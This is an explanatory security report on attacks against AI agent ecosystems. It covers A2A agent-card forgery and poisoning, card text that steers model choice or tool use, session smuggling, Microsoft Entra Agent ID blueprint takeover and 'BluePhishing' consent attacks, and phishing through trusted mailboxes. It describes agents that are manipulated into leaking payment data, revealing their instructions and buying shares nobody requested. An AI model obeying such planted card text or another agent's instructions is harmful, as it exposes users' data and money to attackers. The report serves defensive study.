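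| The model chooses an agent for the task | The agent can do what its card claims |
| The software sends the task to the address in the card | The agent will use the data only for this task |
| The courier's agent sends back questions and results | They concern the parcel |

According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the calling agent can find a card at the standard address on a known domain, in a registry, or through the developer's own settings. The A2A Project's *Agent discovery* page notes that the protocol does not define a standard interface for registries. The protocol also leaves companies to decide which registries to trust.

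Guirao Aguilera and colleagues put the trust boundary at the third step, when outside text enters the model's context. A malicious card can influence the model at that point, before the other agent has done any work.

The specification recommends that the calling agent check the server's TLS certificate, as a web browser does. The check confirms that the agent has reached the domain in the address, but not that the domain belongs to the courier. An attacker can cheaply register a similar domain and get a valid certificate for it, without breaking into anything. The attacker could also break into the courier's real website and replace the card there, which is harder but takes advantage of any vetting the company has already done.

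### Copying a known agent

The simplest attack is to copy a legitimate agent's card and change only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), calls this shadowing. The copy can also use a slightly misspelled name or a similar set of skills. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025), published the month Google released A2A, describes forged cards on malicious domains and warns that they could lead to hijacked tasks and stolen data.

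The attacker still has to get the support agent to fetch the forged card, for instance by listing it in a registry that accepts submissions from anyone. If a developer has entered the courier's real address in the support agent's settings, the agent has no reason to fetch the forged card.

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell a genuine card from ten slightly altered copies. The attack succeeded if the model failed to identify the genuine card, which happened about 82% of the time on average, with little difference between travel, healthcare and finance tasks. Grok 4 resisted best, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

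The models' 82% failure rate is only slightly better than chance, since a model choosing at random would fail about 91% of the time. This suggests that the cards gave the models little basis for choosing. An attacker with one forged card instead of ten would probably succeed less often, because random choice would then fail only half the time.

### Writing a card that wins the task

An attacker can also give the rogue agent a new name and write its card so that the model chooses it. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a test with four dummy agents. One repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth was a rogue agent whose description claimed it was good at everything and included an instruction to choose it. When the tester asked for a conversion from pounds to dollars, the model's reasoning described the currency agent as directly relevant, but the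 model chose the rogue agent.

LevelBlue, a security company, reports testing one query with very short cards and doesn't name the model. The test shows that a card can influence which agent is chosen, but not how often this would work. In LevelBlue's scenario, an attacker has already taken over one of a company's agents and rewrites its card to attract work meant for the others. The attacker could then read the data in those requests or return false answers.

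A card may not need to contain an instruction to have this effect. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave 106 flight-booking requests to GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, along with a list of cards that included two versions of the same ticketing agent. When one version repeated its description three times, the models chose that version about 90% of the time. They chose the version with the shorter name about 97% of the time when the other's name was lengthened.

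The models also responded to tone, choosing a positive description over a negative one about 98% of the time, although a company is unlikely to describe its own agent negatively. In a more realistic test, with two descriptions of similar tone, they chose the more positive one 84% of the time. Both models are now old, and Qiao and colleagues tested the selection step in isolation, so current products may behave differently.

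These attacks work only if a model chooses the agent. Ghumare notes that developers can use their own routing table instead. If the support agent's software always sends parcel questions to the same courier, the wording of another agent's card can't redirect them.

### Using a card to trigger the calling agent's tools

The text of an agent card can also affect how the calling agent uses its own tools. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* demonstrates this with a simulated hotel-booking service. Keysight now includes a simulation of the attack in a product it sells for testing network defenses.

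In Keysight's test, the calling agent fetched and stored the cards of outside agents before any user made a request. One card's description contained planted instructions. A user then asked for a hotel room, giving a name, travel dates and payment card details. The calling agent's software gave the model this request, all the stored cards and a list of available tools, and prompted it to plan the work.

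The first step in the model's plan sent the whole booking request, including the payment details, to an address the attacker controlled, and the second passed the task to the hotel-booking agent as usual. The software carried out both steps because each used an approved tool and the request was correctly formed.

Keysight gives no success rate. The attack also required a tool that could send any data to any address. Zenity Labs' attack similarly required an email tool that let the model fill in the recipient.

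A hostile agent that wins the booking would receive the customer's details anyway, so the technique would be more useful to an attacker when the booking goes to a different agent. It may work in that case because the model sees every stored agent card, including those of agents it doesn't choose, but Keysight doesn't report testing this.

A poisoned card might target an email tool in the same way. In the talk *One Agent to Rule Them All*, Cohen, of Zenity, lists phishing among the results of putting an outside card's text into the calling agent's instructions. The talk's abstract doesn't describe the test.

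### Ten ways to manipulate a card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort card attacks into ten classes, in three groups according to the attacker's aim.

| Aim | Class | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate selection | Indirect injection | Puts instructions to the model in the card |
| Manipulate selection | Ranking manipulation | Makes exaggerated or unsupported claims |
| Manipulate selection | Evaluator manipulation | Asks automated security checks for a favorable verdict |
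| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | Advertises skills that differ from what the agent really does |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill chaining | Lists skills that look harmless separately but are dangerous together |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Out-of-context skills | Adds skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with unusual characters |
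| Evade detection | Context pollution | Surrounds malicious text with harmless text |
| Evade detection | URL pivot | Uses a misleading address |
| Evade detection | Metadata gaps | Leaves information missing or contradictory |

One card can combine several of these techniques. LevelBlue's rogue card used both an instruction and an exaggerated claim. Keysight's card was also an indirect injection, but it changed how the calling agent used tools rather than which agent it chose.

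The list of ten classes has no separate class for a faithful copy of another agent's card. The closest is the URL pivot, which covers deceptive domains. The omission matters for detection because a good copy may contain nothing unusual except its address. The same researchers built a detector for the ten classes, called SECCARD, but its accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses.

### Adding hidden turns to a conversation

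A defender can inspect a card before the calling agent uses it. But in agent session smuggling, the hostile agent can have an ordinary card and send its instructions during the conversation. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, named and demonstrated this attack.

A2A lets a called agent pause a task and ask for more information. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that asks where the user wants to fly from and to. The calling and called agents may exchange several messages before the task is finished. Users usually see only the final answer, so a hostile agent can use the earlier messages to request data or give instructions without the user noticing.

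Unit 42 built a financial assistant as the calling agent and a research assistant as the hostile agent. In the first demonstration, the user asked the financial assistant for their investment portfolio and then for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually disclosing its instructions, its tools and its earlier conversation with the user.

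In the second demonstration, the research assistant provided the news summary but also sent instructions to buy shares. The financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew about the purchasing tool, from public information or an attack like the first one. The financial assistant must also have been able to buy shares without asking the user to confirm.

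Both demonstrations took place in a test system, and Unit 42 gives no success rate. It had not seen the attack used against real companies. It says the attack doesn't depend on a flaw in A2A and could work with any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation and remember it. The risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents, because it is then harder for an attacker to add a hostile one.

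A hostile agent with its own language model, unlike text planted in a ServiceNow ticket, can adapt each message to the previous reply and learn which tools are available before trying to use one.

If the support agent can email anyone, a false courier agent might say it can't look up the parcel until the support agent emails the customer a particular message. Neither of Unit 42's demonstrations involved email, but the share purchase shows that a called agent can sometimes trigger a tool unrelated to the user's request.

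### What a signed card shows

An operator can digitally sign its card. The operator's software converts the card to a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and signs it with a private key. The calling agent's software converts the card the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the card since the operator signed it, the check fails.

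Sources disagree about whether a signed agent card establishes who the operator is. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues write that a signature establishes who published the card, and Unit 42 says signed cards eliminate impersonation. Ghumare writes that signing protects the card's integrity but does not establish identity.

Whether a signature proves who issued a card depends on how the calling agent gets the public key. The specification allows the agent to fetch the key from an address supplied with the signature or look it up in its own store of trusted keys. An attacker can sign a forged card with their own key and supply that key's address, and the signature will be valid. The support agent can tell that a card came from the courier only if the company already knows which key belongs to the courier.

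A signature helps if an attacker breaks into the courier's website but doesn't get the signing key, because the attacker can't produce a valid signature for a replacement card. But the support agent also has to reject unsigned cards, or the attacker can publish the replacement without a signature.

Many systems may not verify the signature on an agent's card. Signing is optional under A2A, and the specification recommends, but does not require, that calling agents verify a card's signature before trusting it. AG2, a framework for building agents, leaves it to developers to turn on signing and verification, according to its *Card signing* documentation. Once verification is on, AG2 also checks cards that come from a registry or a local copy.

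A card signed by the right company can still contain false claims. The company may exaggerate what its agent can do, or its card may contain instructions aimed at the calling agent's model. Its agent may also have functions that the card doesn't mention, which Li and colleagues call capability cloaking. They placed one such agent in a group of ordinary ones, and the system did not detect it in any trial. Performance on normal tasks also fell in all three areas they tested, for example from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance.

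A legitimate agent can also become malicious later. Its operator, or an attacker who has taken it over, could change its behavior without changing its signed card.

### Spoofing under other protocols

Other agent protocols have similar problems if a calling agent must choose among descriptions that strangers wrote. Li and colleagues repeated their spoofing test on the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which has its own equivalent of an agent card. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, compared with about 82% under A2A. The A2A figure is an average over several models, so the gap may reflect the choice of models rather than the protocols.

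*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares A2A with two other protocols, CORAL and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). The researchers tested implementations of CORAL and ACP but relied on published research for A2A. CORAL routes messages through a central server and links identities to blockchain wallets, which partly protects against spoofing, but the tested version had serious failures in checking who was connecting and what they were allowed to do. ACP's protection depends on optional signatures.

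The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data rather than to other agents, but models also read the tools' descriptions. A malicious server can offer a tool with the same name as a trusted one or put instructions in a tool's description. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found that eight of their ten attack classes apply directly to MCP.

| Protocol or framework | How agents or tools become available | Evidence on spoofing |
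|---|---|---|
| A2A | Cards from known domains, registries or settings | Models missed the genuine card about 82% of the time |
| ANP | Published agent descriptions | Attack succeeded 98% of the time |
| ACP | Registries, files or direct queries | Protection depends on optional signatures |
| CORAL | A central server with wallet-based identities | Partly protected by design, but weak access checks in testing |
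| MCP | Tool descriptions from connected servers | Servers can copy the names of trusted tools |
| LangGraph | Connections that developers build | No automatic discovery for an attacker to spoof |

LevelBlue considers A2A more exposed than MCP because A2A agents are normally remote, while MCP tools mostly run on the same machine as the program that uses them. An attacker who can change those tools has already broken into the machine. But MCP servers can also be distributed as software packages, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues warn that this and the local access some servers have can increase the harm.

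MCP is less suited to session smuggling. Unit 42 says MCP servers generally handle each tool request separately and don't use language models themselves, so they are less able to adapt an attack over several messages.

LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent systems, avoids card spoofing because it has no automatic discovery. Companies using A2A can get much of the same protection by entering the addresses of the agents they use by hand, but they then lose automatic discovery, one of the protocol's main purposes.

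### How many agents publish cards?

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also looked for agent cards on the public internet. They checked 36.1 million registered domains from a March 2026 web index and found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

Two annotators independently read all 310 cards and agreed on 300 of them. They disagreed about whether the other ten were benign or suspicious, and settled these by discussion. Their final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious, so they judged about 9% of the cards untrustworthy.

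The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent. Along with ordinary marketing claims, it included a statement that the agent should be the top recommendation for certain requests. Both annotators considered this an attempt to influence other agents' choices. It is much less serious than Keysight's attack because it promotes a product and isn't meant to take data.

The labels describe the text of the cards, not how the agents behaved. A suspicious label doesn't mean that an agent attacked anyone, since unsupported performance claims are also common in honest advertising. An agent that secretly copied the data it received could still have a benign card, and so could a careful imitation of another company's agent.

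The survey probably also missed many agents. It checked registered domains, but the specification's examples put agents on subdomains. It could not count cards on private networks or in private registries. The researchers kept only cards with all the fields that version 1.0 requires, which would exclude many agents that use older formats. The count may therefore greatly understate how much companies use A2A, particularly between their own agents. In a 2026 survey that the researchers cite, 57% of professionals said their organizations had agents in production, though not necessarily ones that use A2A.

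The public network of agents that discover and hire one another was still very small in 2026, so an attacker who publishes a malicious card and waits for strangers' agents to find it would probably have few victims. The evidence for this is only indirect, because the count of public agents covers those that offer services and not those looking for them. The risk is greater for a company that uses an open registry or lets its agents search for new partners. A company whose agents call only a few known outside agents has little exposure to forged cards, but session smuggling could still affect it if one of those agents became hostile.

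## How can a hostile agent obtain an official identity in a company's directory?

Forging an agent card does not give an attacker an account in the company's systems. The attacker can get one in the company's directory by taking over a blueprint the company already uses, persuading someone at the company to approve a blueprint the attacker controls, or registering a new blueprint from an employee's account.

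Researchers have demonstrated takeover and approval attacks on Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Microsoft's directory service that manages accounts for agents. A company may be using Agent ID without having decided to. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio automatically adds a blueprint to a company's tenant when the company enables it, and creates an identity when an employee builds an agent.

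### One credential for up to 250 agents

*Entra Agent ID* (2026), a series of posts from the cloud-monitoring company Datadog, explains how Agent ID extends Microsoft's older model for applications. In the older model, a developer registers an application once, and each tenant that uses it gets one account for it. With Agent ID, one registration can have hundreds of accounts in each tenant.

| Object | Purpose | Number |
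|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Holds the credential and the shared settings | One, in the publisher's tenant |
| Blueprint principal | Represents the blueprint in a tenant and creates agent identities there | One in each tenant that uses the blueprint |
| Agent identity | The account an agent normally works under | Up to 250 per blueprint in each tenant |
| Agent user | An optional user account, which can have a mailbox and join Teams channels | At most one per agent identity |

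Datadog notes that keeping the credential, such as a secret or certificate, on the blueprint protects against one known attack on applications, where an attacker adds a credential to an application's account in a single tenant. Each account under the blueprint has to authenticate through the blueprint instead.

Suppose the support agent has its own agent identity and needs to use the mail service. Its software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and specifies the agent identity it will act as. Entra returns a token that can only be used in a further exchange. The software then presents this token as proof that it may act as the agent identity, and Entra returns an access token for the mail service. To act as an agent user, the software must make one more exchange.

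Anyone who has the blueprint's credential can do the same for any agent identity under it. Companies configure agents' credentials on the blueprint, according to the same Microsoft page that describes each agent as having its own. So if a blueprint's credential leaks, giving every agent a separate identity, as Microsoft advises, doesn't protect the agents that share that blueprint.

The exposure can extend to other companies, because a software vendor can publish a blueprint that customers add to their own tenants while the vendor keeps the credential. A customer can disable or delete its blueprint principal, but it must rely on the vendor to protect the credential.

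### A compromise that crosses between tenants

The second part of Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) demonstrates this with two tenants, a corporation's and its subsidiary's. The corporation had published a blueprint called People Team Agents. The subsidiary had used it to create the Temporary Access Agent, which helped employees locked out of their accounts. This agent could look up users and issue a temporary access pass, a code that lets someone sign in without their password or multifactor authentication.

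The attacker started with the account of a user who had the Agent ID Administrator role in the corporate tenant. Datadog assumed this access and didn't show how the attacker got it. The attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker added a new secret to the blueprint, which the role allows.
2. The blueprint had no agent identities in the corporate tenant, so the attacker looked for other tenants that might use it. A guest account revealed the subsidiary's domain, and from that the attacker looked up its tenant identifier, which is public.
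3. The attacker used the new secret to authenticate as the blueprint principal in the subsidiary's tenant.
4. The blueprint principal's automatic right to create agents also let the attacker list the existing ones, including the Temporary Access Agent.
5. The attacker carried out the token exchange and received a token for that agent.
6. The attacker used the token to issue an eight-hour pass for an account named "globaladmin" and signed in. The account had the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in an Entra tenant.

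None of these steps relied on a software flaw. The subsidiary's administrator had consented to the blueprint, and the two tenants needed no other relationship. But the attacker had to start with a powerful account and reach a powerful agent. If the subsidiary's agent had only been able to read a staff directory, the attacker would have gained much less.

Datadog compares the scenario to the Midnight Blizzard breach, in which attackers used their control of a third-party application registered in one tenant to gain elevated privileges in another. The breach involved an ordinary application rather than an agent, but it shows that real attackers have crossed between tenants this way.

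For the support mailbox, a blueprint takeover would be more serious than a connected hostile agent, because an attacker with the blueprint's credential bypasses the support agent's model and instructions and isn't limited to the tools the agent's owner set up. The attacker can read the mailbox and send from it if the agent identity has both permissions.

### Who can take over a blueprint?

Compass Security, a security testing company, tried to change blueprints and the accounts beneath them using various roles and permissions. Sixty of roughly 460 attempts succeeded. Blueprint owners, Agent ID Administrators and AI Administrators could perform every action the company tested on a blueprint, including adding a credential. Sponsors, who are supposed to be accountable for agents, could only add other sponsors.

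Blueprint ownership may be the easiest of these for an attacker to obtain, because an owner doesn't have to be an administrator. In one test, Compass Security acted as an attacker who had taken over a blueprint owner's account. It added a secret to the blueprint and used it to authenticate as one of the blueprint's agent identities. That agent had permission to assign directory roles, so Compass Security used it to make the owner's account a Global Administrator.

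Microsoft's documentation might lead administrators to underestimate this risk. Microsoft says that adding a secret or certificate requires the Agent ID Administrator role, but Compass Security did it with an owner account that lacked that role. Anyone who creates a blueprint automatically becomes its owner.

Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026) reports that the Agent ID Administrator role, meant only for agent-related objects, also allowed takeovers of service principals, the accounts that applications use. MPT Solutions' *The 'Agent-Only' Role That Wasn't* says Microsoft finished fixing this on April 9, 2026. Datadog's demonstration, published in June, used only powers that the role is supposed to have, so the fix doesn't prevent that attack.

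Microsoft bars agents from some powerful permissions and roles, including Global Administrator, which limits what an attacker can gain. But Compass Security found that an agent can hold the Exchange Administrator role, which lets it manage the company's mail system.

Entra's limits on individual permissions also have gaps. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity, and Entra blocked 97 of them. The other 944 included six that Compass Security considers dangerous. Microsoft lists Application.ReadWrite.All, which allows management of all applications, as blocked, but Compass Security could still assign Application.ReadUpdate.All, which lets an agent add credentials to existing applications.

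### BluePhishing

An attacker who can't take over a company's agent blueprint can try to get the company to accept the attacker's own. This is a form of consent phishing, in which the victim approves access for something the attacker controls, so the attacker doesn't need a password. *BluePhishing* (2026), from the email security company Proofpoint, applies the technique to agent blueprints.

*250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, describes an attack in which the attacker creates a blueprint in their own tenant and sends the victim a link to Microsoft's real consent screen. An administrator can approve permissions for the whole organization, while an ordinary employee can delegate only their own access.

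When the victim consents, Entra creates a blueprint principal in the company's tenant. In Proofpoint's tests, Entra also gave this principal the AgentIdentity.CreateAsManager permission, which allows it to create agent identities. The attacker then used the blueprint's secret, which had never left the attacker's control, to create an agent in the company's tenant and get a token for it. With that token, the agent could read information about the company's users and groups.

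The consent screen is genuine, so checking its web address doesn't help the victim. The requested permissions may not help either, because a legitimate vendor's agent might ask for similar ones.

Compass Security had demonstrated much the same attack in June 2026, with worse consequences. In its test, an administrator approved the Application.ReadUpdate.All permission, and the new agent inherited it. The attacker could then add a credential to one of the company's existing applications and impersonate that application. Removing the hostile blueprint afterwards would not have removed the credential.

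The attacker also has to name a sponsor for each new agent. Compass Security needed only the sign-in name of a user in the victim's tenant, and it reports no step where that user had to agree. An investigator who looked up a hostile agent's sponsor could therefore find an employee who had never heard of the agent.

Neither demonstration involved email. A new agent identity has no mailbox. Agent users can have one, but an administrator must separately permit a blueprint principal to create agent users. An administrator who also approved that permission could let the attacker create user accounts in the company's tenant. The agent might also be able to use existing mailboxes if the victim had approved mail permissions that it could inherit.

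Antipov reports that Proofpoint told Microsoft about the technique before publishing it, and that there is no evidence of its use in real attacks.

### Permissions that the agent's record doesn't show

Inherited permissions save administrators from approving the same access for every agent. An agent can inherit a permission only if the blueprint's settings allow it and someone at the company has consented to it for the blueprint principal. New agent identities then receive the permission without another consent prompt, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*.

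The publisher can make either individual permissions or all permissions for a given service inheritable. With the broader setting, any permission the company later grants to the blueprint principal for that service also passes to the blueprint's agents. One approval can therefore increase the access of up to 250 agents.

In Proofpoint's tests, inherited delegated permissions did not appear in Entra or in Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to read the directory. According to Datadog, Entra adds these permissions when it issues a token, so they don't appear on the agent identity itself. An administrator who checks only the agent's record might conclude that the agent has no access.

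Compass Security found that an administrator can still combine the blueprint's settings with the permissions granted to the blueprint principal to work out what an agent has inherited. But in BluePhishing, those settings belong to a blueprint in the attacker's tenant, so it is safest to assume that the hostile agents can inherit everything the company granted to the blueprint principal. Datadog advises administrators to review blueprints as well as agent identities.

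Sources differ on which kinds of permission agents can inherit. Datadog and *Manage agent identities in your organization* describe only delegated permissions, but the token in Compass Security's May 2026 test contained an inherited application permission. This is good evidence that agents could inherit application permissions at the time. The difference matters because application permissions work without a signed-in user.

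Antipov doesn't say whether a user had to be signed in when Proofpoint's agent read the directory. If one did, an attacker relying on delegated permissions would have to keep a victim involved after the original consent.

### CoPhish

CoPhish, an earlier attack that Datadog described in October 2025, also uses a real Microsoft page. The attacker uses the agent only as a lure to get the victim's own token.

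According to Techzine, an attacker builds an agent in Copilot Studio, using a license or free trial in their own tenant. The victim receives a link to the agent, which is hosted on a legitimate Microsoft site. The agent's built-in Login button then sends the victim to approve a malicious application. Datadog found that after the victim approved it, the agent could forward the victim's token to the attacker.

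| | CoPhish | BluePhishing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the hostile agent is | In the attacker's tenant | In the victim's tenant |
| What the victim approves | An application | A blueprint |
| What the attacker gets | A token with the victim's rights | Agent identities with tokens of their own |
| How the company ends the access | Revokes the tokens and the application's consent | Disables or removes the blueprint principal |

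In the attack Techzine describes, the attacker builds the agent and doesn't need to hijack anyone else's, so the headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* is misleading. The TechRadar article quotes Microsoft as saying that the technique relies on social engineering and that the company is considering further safeguards for its consent screens.

Both attacks require social engineering, but they affect the company's directory differently. CoPhish does not give the attacker's Copilot Studio agent an identity there, so a defender looking for hostile agents in the tenant would find none. The defender would have to look for the malicious application or unusual use of the victim's account.

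### What Microsoft changed in November 2026

Microsoft announced two changes to Agent ID that affect these attacks in opposite ways. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* (Nair, 2026) gives November 4 as the start date for both, and Microsoft expected to finish introducing them by late November.

One change requires an administrator to explicitly grant a blueprint principal the right to create agents. Previously, every blueprint principal received this right automatically, and administrators could stop one from creating agents only by disabling or removing it. Nair warns that legitimate agents that relied on the automatic right may receive errors when they try to create new identities.

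The new rule should block BluePhishing as Proofpoint demonstrated it. The victim could still approve the attacker's blueprint, but the blueprint principal could not create an agent. Compass Security found that a blueprint principal can't use most of its permissions itself, so they would be of little use to the attacker without an agent. This is inferred from earlier tests, and the accounts by Nair and Antipov include no test of the attack under the new rule.

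An attacker could still request the creation right along with the other permissions. Because it is an application permission, an ordinary employee generally couldn't approve it, so the change appears to block the attack through an ordinary employee's consent. An administrator can still be tricked into approving it, and might not find the request strange because legitimate blueprints that create agents now need the same right.

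Asböck (2026), in *Permission update for the AI Administrator role in Entra ID*, reports that AI Administrators can now consent to delegated permissions on behalf of the whole organization. An attacker who needs that consent could target someone with this role.

Ending the automatic right does little to prevent the takeover Datadog demonstrated. The attacker used that right to find the Temporary Access Agent, but the blueprint's secret was enough to impersonate the agent. Under the new rule, the attacker might have to learn the agent's identifier some other way, but the token exchange would still work.

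Microsoft's other change lets ordinary users register blueprints by default. Before November, only administrators and people with the Agent ID Developer or Agent ID Administrator role could do so, according to Agder in the cloud's *Hooray! Your users are about to become agent architects!* (2026). Administrators can turn the new setting off, but this doesn't remove blueprints users have already created. The setting is separate from the one for ordinary applications, so a company that stopped its employees from registering applications may still let them register blueprints.

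In *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, Redmond (2026) welcomes the control but strongly objects to Microsoft leaving it on by default. Antipov notes that the change gives attackers more possible targets.

The change could help an attacker who has taken over an ordinary employee's account, or an employee who is about to leave, because either could register a blueprint in the company's own tenant and automatically become its owner. Microsoft's documentation from before the change says that owners can create agent identities without an Agent ID role, and Compass Security's tests suggest they can also add a secret. The change doesn't make BluePhishing easier, because the attacker in that case registers the blueprint in a tenant they already control.

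The attacker could then have an agent identity with a plausible name, such as "Customer Support Agent", and a credential that doesn't depend on the employee's password. Resetting that password would not remove the blueprint or its secret. This is a possible consequence of Microsoft's rules, not a demonstrated attack. The new identity would start with few permissions, so the attacker would still need someone with the authority to grant it access to send from the support mailbox.

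## Why does the email look genuine, and have real victims been hit?

A phishing email sent through the support agent looks genuine because it comes from the company's real support address and mail service. It therefore passes the receiving mail service's check that a message comes from the domain it names. Criminals already exploit other trusted services for the same reason, but confirmed cases of attacks through enterprise agents are much harder to find.

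### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

The original email standards let a sender write any address in the From line. Three later standards help a receiving mail service detect forgeries using records that a domain's owner publishes in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.

With Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the receiving service checks whether the server that sent a message is on the domain owner's published list of permitted servers. SPF uses the domain in the message's return address, where delivery failure notices go. Recipients don't normally see this address, and it can differ from the one in the From line.

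With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending service uses a private key to sign the body and some of the headers, such as the subject. The receiving service verifies the signature with a public key from the signing domain's DNS records. A valid signature shows that the signer had the private key and that the signed parts haven't changed since. Forwarding often causes SPF to fail but usually leaves the DKIM signature valid.

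An attacker could pass both checks for their own domain and still put the company's address in the From line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) addresses this by requiring a message to pass SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The domain's owner can also publish a policy asking receiving services to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

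### How the support agent's email does on these checks

The table compares the support agent's email with two ordinary ways of imitating a company. It assumes the company has set up all three standards correctly.

| Check | Forged email from the attacker's server | Email from a lookalike domain | Email from the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | Fails, or passes only for the attacker's domain | Passes for the lookalike domain | Passes for the company's domain |
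| DKIM | Has no valid signature from the company | Has a valid signature from the lookalike domain | Has a valid signature from the company |
| DMARC | Fails | Passes for the lookalike domain | Passes for the company's domain |

The support agent's email comes from the correct address, on a domain with a long history of ordinary mail. It therefore lacks two signs that may expose a lookalike, a slightly wrong address that a customer might notice and a newly registered domain that a mail filter might distrust.

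A stricter DMARC policy doesn't help either, since it applies only to messages that fail. If the company has set up the standards badly, the phishing email gets the same results as the rest of the company's mail, so the receiving service still can't use those results to tell the two apart.

### What a filter can still use

A filter can still examine a message's links, wording and recipients, and how many similar messages the sender has sent.

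If a customer replies to the phishing email, the reply normally goes to the real support mailbox, which the attacker may not be able to read. The attacker therefore usually has to include another way to respond, such as a link or a phone number, and a filter can check whether that link or number belongs to the company.

A link to a familiar domain can still be dangerous. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes a campaign in which a meeting link used a genuine google.com address to redirect victims to an unrelated site. The link passed reputation checks.

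The same campaign shows why wording is becoming less useful for spotting phishing. One attacker contacted more than 30 real estate agents at one company, each from a different account, about a different property and in different words. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. Proofpoint, which sells email security, argues that filters should look at what the sender wants the recipient to do, because generative AI can make any message look normal. That argument applies especially to the support agent, whose model may write the phishing email in the same style as the company's ordinary replies.

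The recipients may be more revealing. A support mailbox mostly sends mail to customers who have asked for help, so a message to someone with no open request is unusual. Only the company can detect this, by checking outgoing mail against its support records, because the customer's mail service doesn't have access to those records.

Both sides can see a sudden rise in email volume, but an attacker can avoid causing one by emailing only a few well-chosen customers. Those messages would not stand out among a busy support team's normal mail.

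### Damage to the company's domain

Mail services also track each domain's reputation, using signals such as how often recipients mark its messages as spam and how many messages go to addresses that don't exist. SPF and DKIM make this tracking more reliable because they tie each message to a domain. As a result, when the support agent sends phishing emails, the complaints count against the company.

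If the reputation of a company's email domain falls far enough, mail services may reject its messages or send them to spam folders, including legitimate ones such as invoices and password resets. Zenity Labs warned that its Connected Agents attack could cause this, but didn't measure the effect.

The damage to the domain's reputation depends on how the attacker uses the mailbox. A large spam run would hurt it most but is the easiest to notice, while a small, targeted campaign might barely affect it. Recovery can be slow because the company first has to find out which agent is sending the mail, and the receiving email providers then decide when to trust the domain again.

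### Grading the evidence

The evidence for these attacks falls into three grades. A laboratory demonstration shows that an attack works in a controlled test. Comparable abuse shows that criminals exploit the same kind of trust, but through a service, application or tool other than an enterprise agent. In a confirmed attack, a trusted enterprise agent used its own tools to harm a real victim.

The Connected Agents attack, the planted ServiceNow ticket and BluePhishing are all laboratory demonstrations. Antipov reports no evidence of real BluePhishing attacks, although the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, suggests that criminals already use the technique.

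Criminals have good reason to want a genuine business address. In business email compromise, they take over or imitate a business contact's email account. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025, with reported losses of about $3.05 billion, according to The Hacker News. These figures include cases with and without AI.

### Phishing sent by Google and OpenAI

In December 2025, the security company Check Point reported that criminals were sending phishing emails through Google Cloud Application Integration, a workflow automation service that can also send email. *Phishing campaign abuses Google Cloud Application to impersonate legitimate Google emails* (Paganini, 2026) reports that nearly 9,400 emails were sent to about 3,200 customers over two weeks.

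The emails came from a real Google address. ThaiCERT's *New Phishing Campaign Abuses Google Cloud Features to Send Highly Convincing Emails* (2026) says they could get past spam filters and common checks on the sender's domain. The campaign averaged only about three emails per customer, so volume would have been a weak signal for any one recipient's filter. Mail services also can't easily block Google's domain, but they could more easily block a smaller company's domain if its support agent sent phishing emails.

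Scammers have used OpenAI's invitations in a similar way. CybersecAsia's *Scammers abuse popular collaboration tools to send phishing emails* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky found attackers had created organizations on OpenAI's platform, put their message in the organization's name, and invited their targets to join. OpenAI's own system sent the invitations.

This case shows that a fixed email template gives only limited protection. If the attacker can fill in a name or note in the support agent's standard delivery notice, that field may be enough for a scam.

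In both campaigns, a trusted system sent the attacker's message under its own name, which closely resembles how an attacker would use the support mailbox. But neither service was an enterprise agent, and the attackers used ordinary features without needing to manipulate a model.

### An impostor email tool

In September 2025, an attacker got companies' agents to use a hostile tool called postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. According to The Hacker News (2025), it copied an official Postmark library of the same name. Its developer published it on npm, a public registry of software packages.

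The security company Koi found that the first 15 or so versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, added one line of code that secretly sent the developer a blind copy of every email. Recipients couldn't see the extra address, and the text of the emails didn't change.

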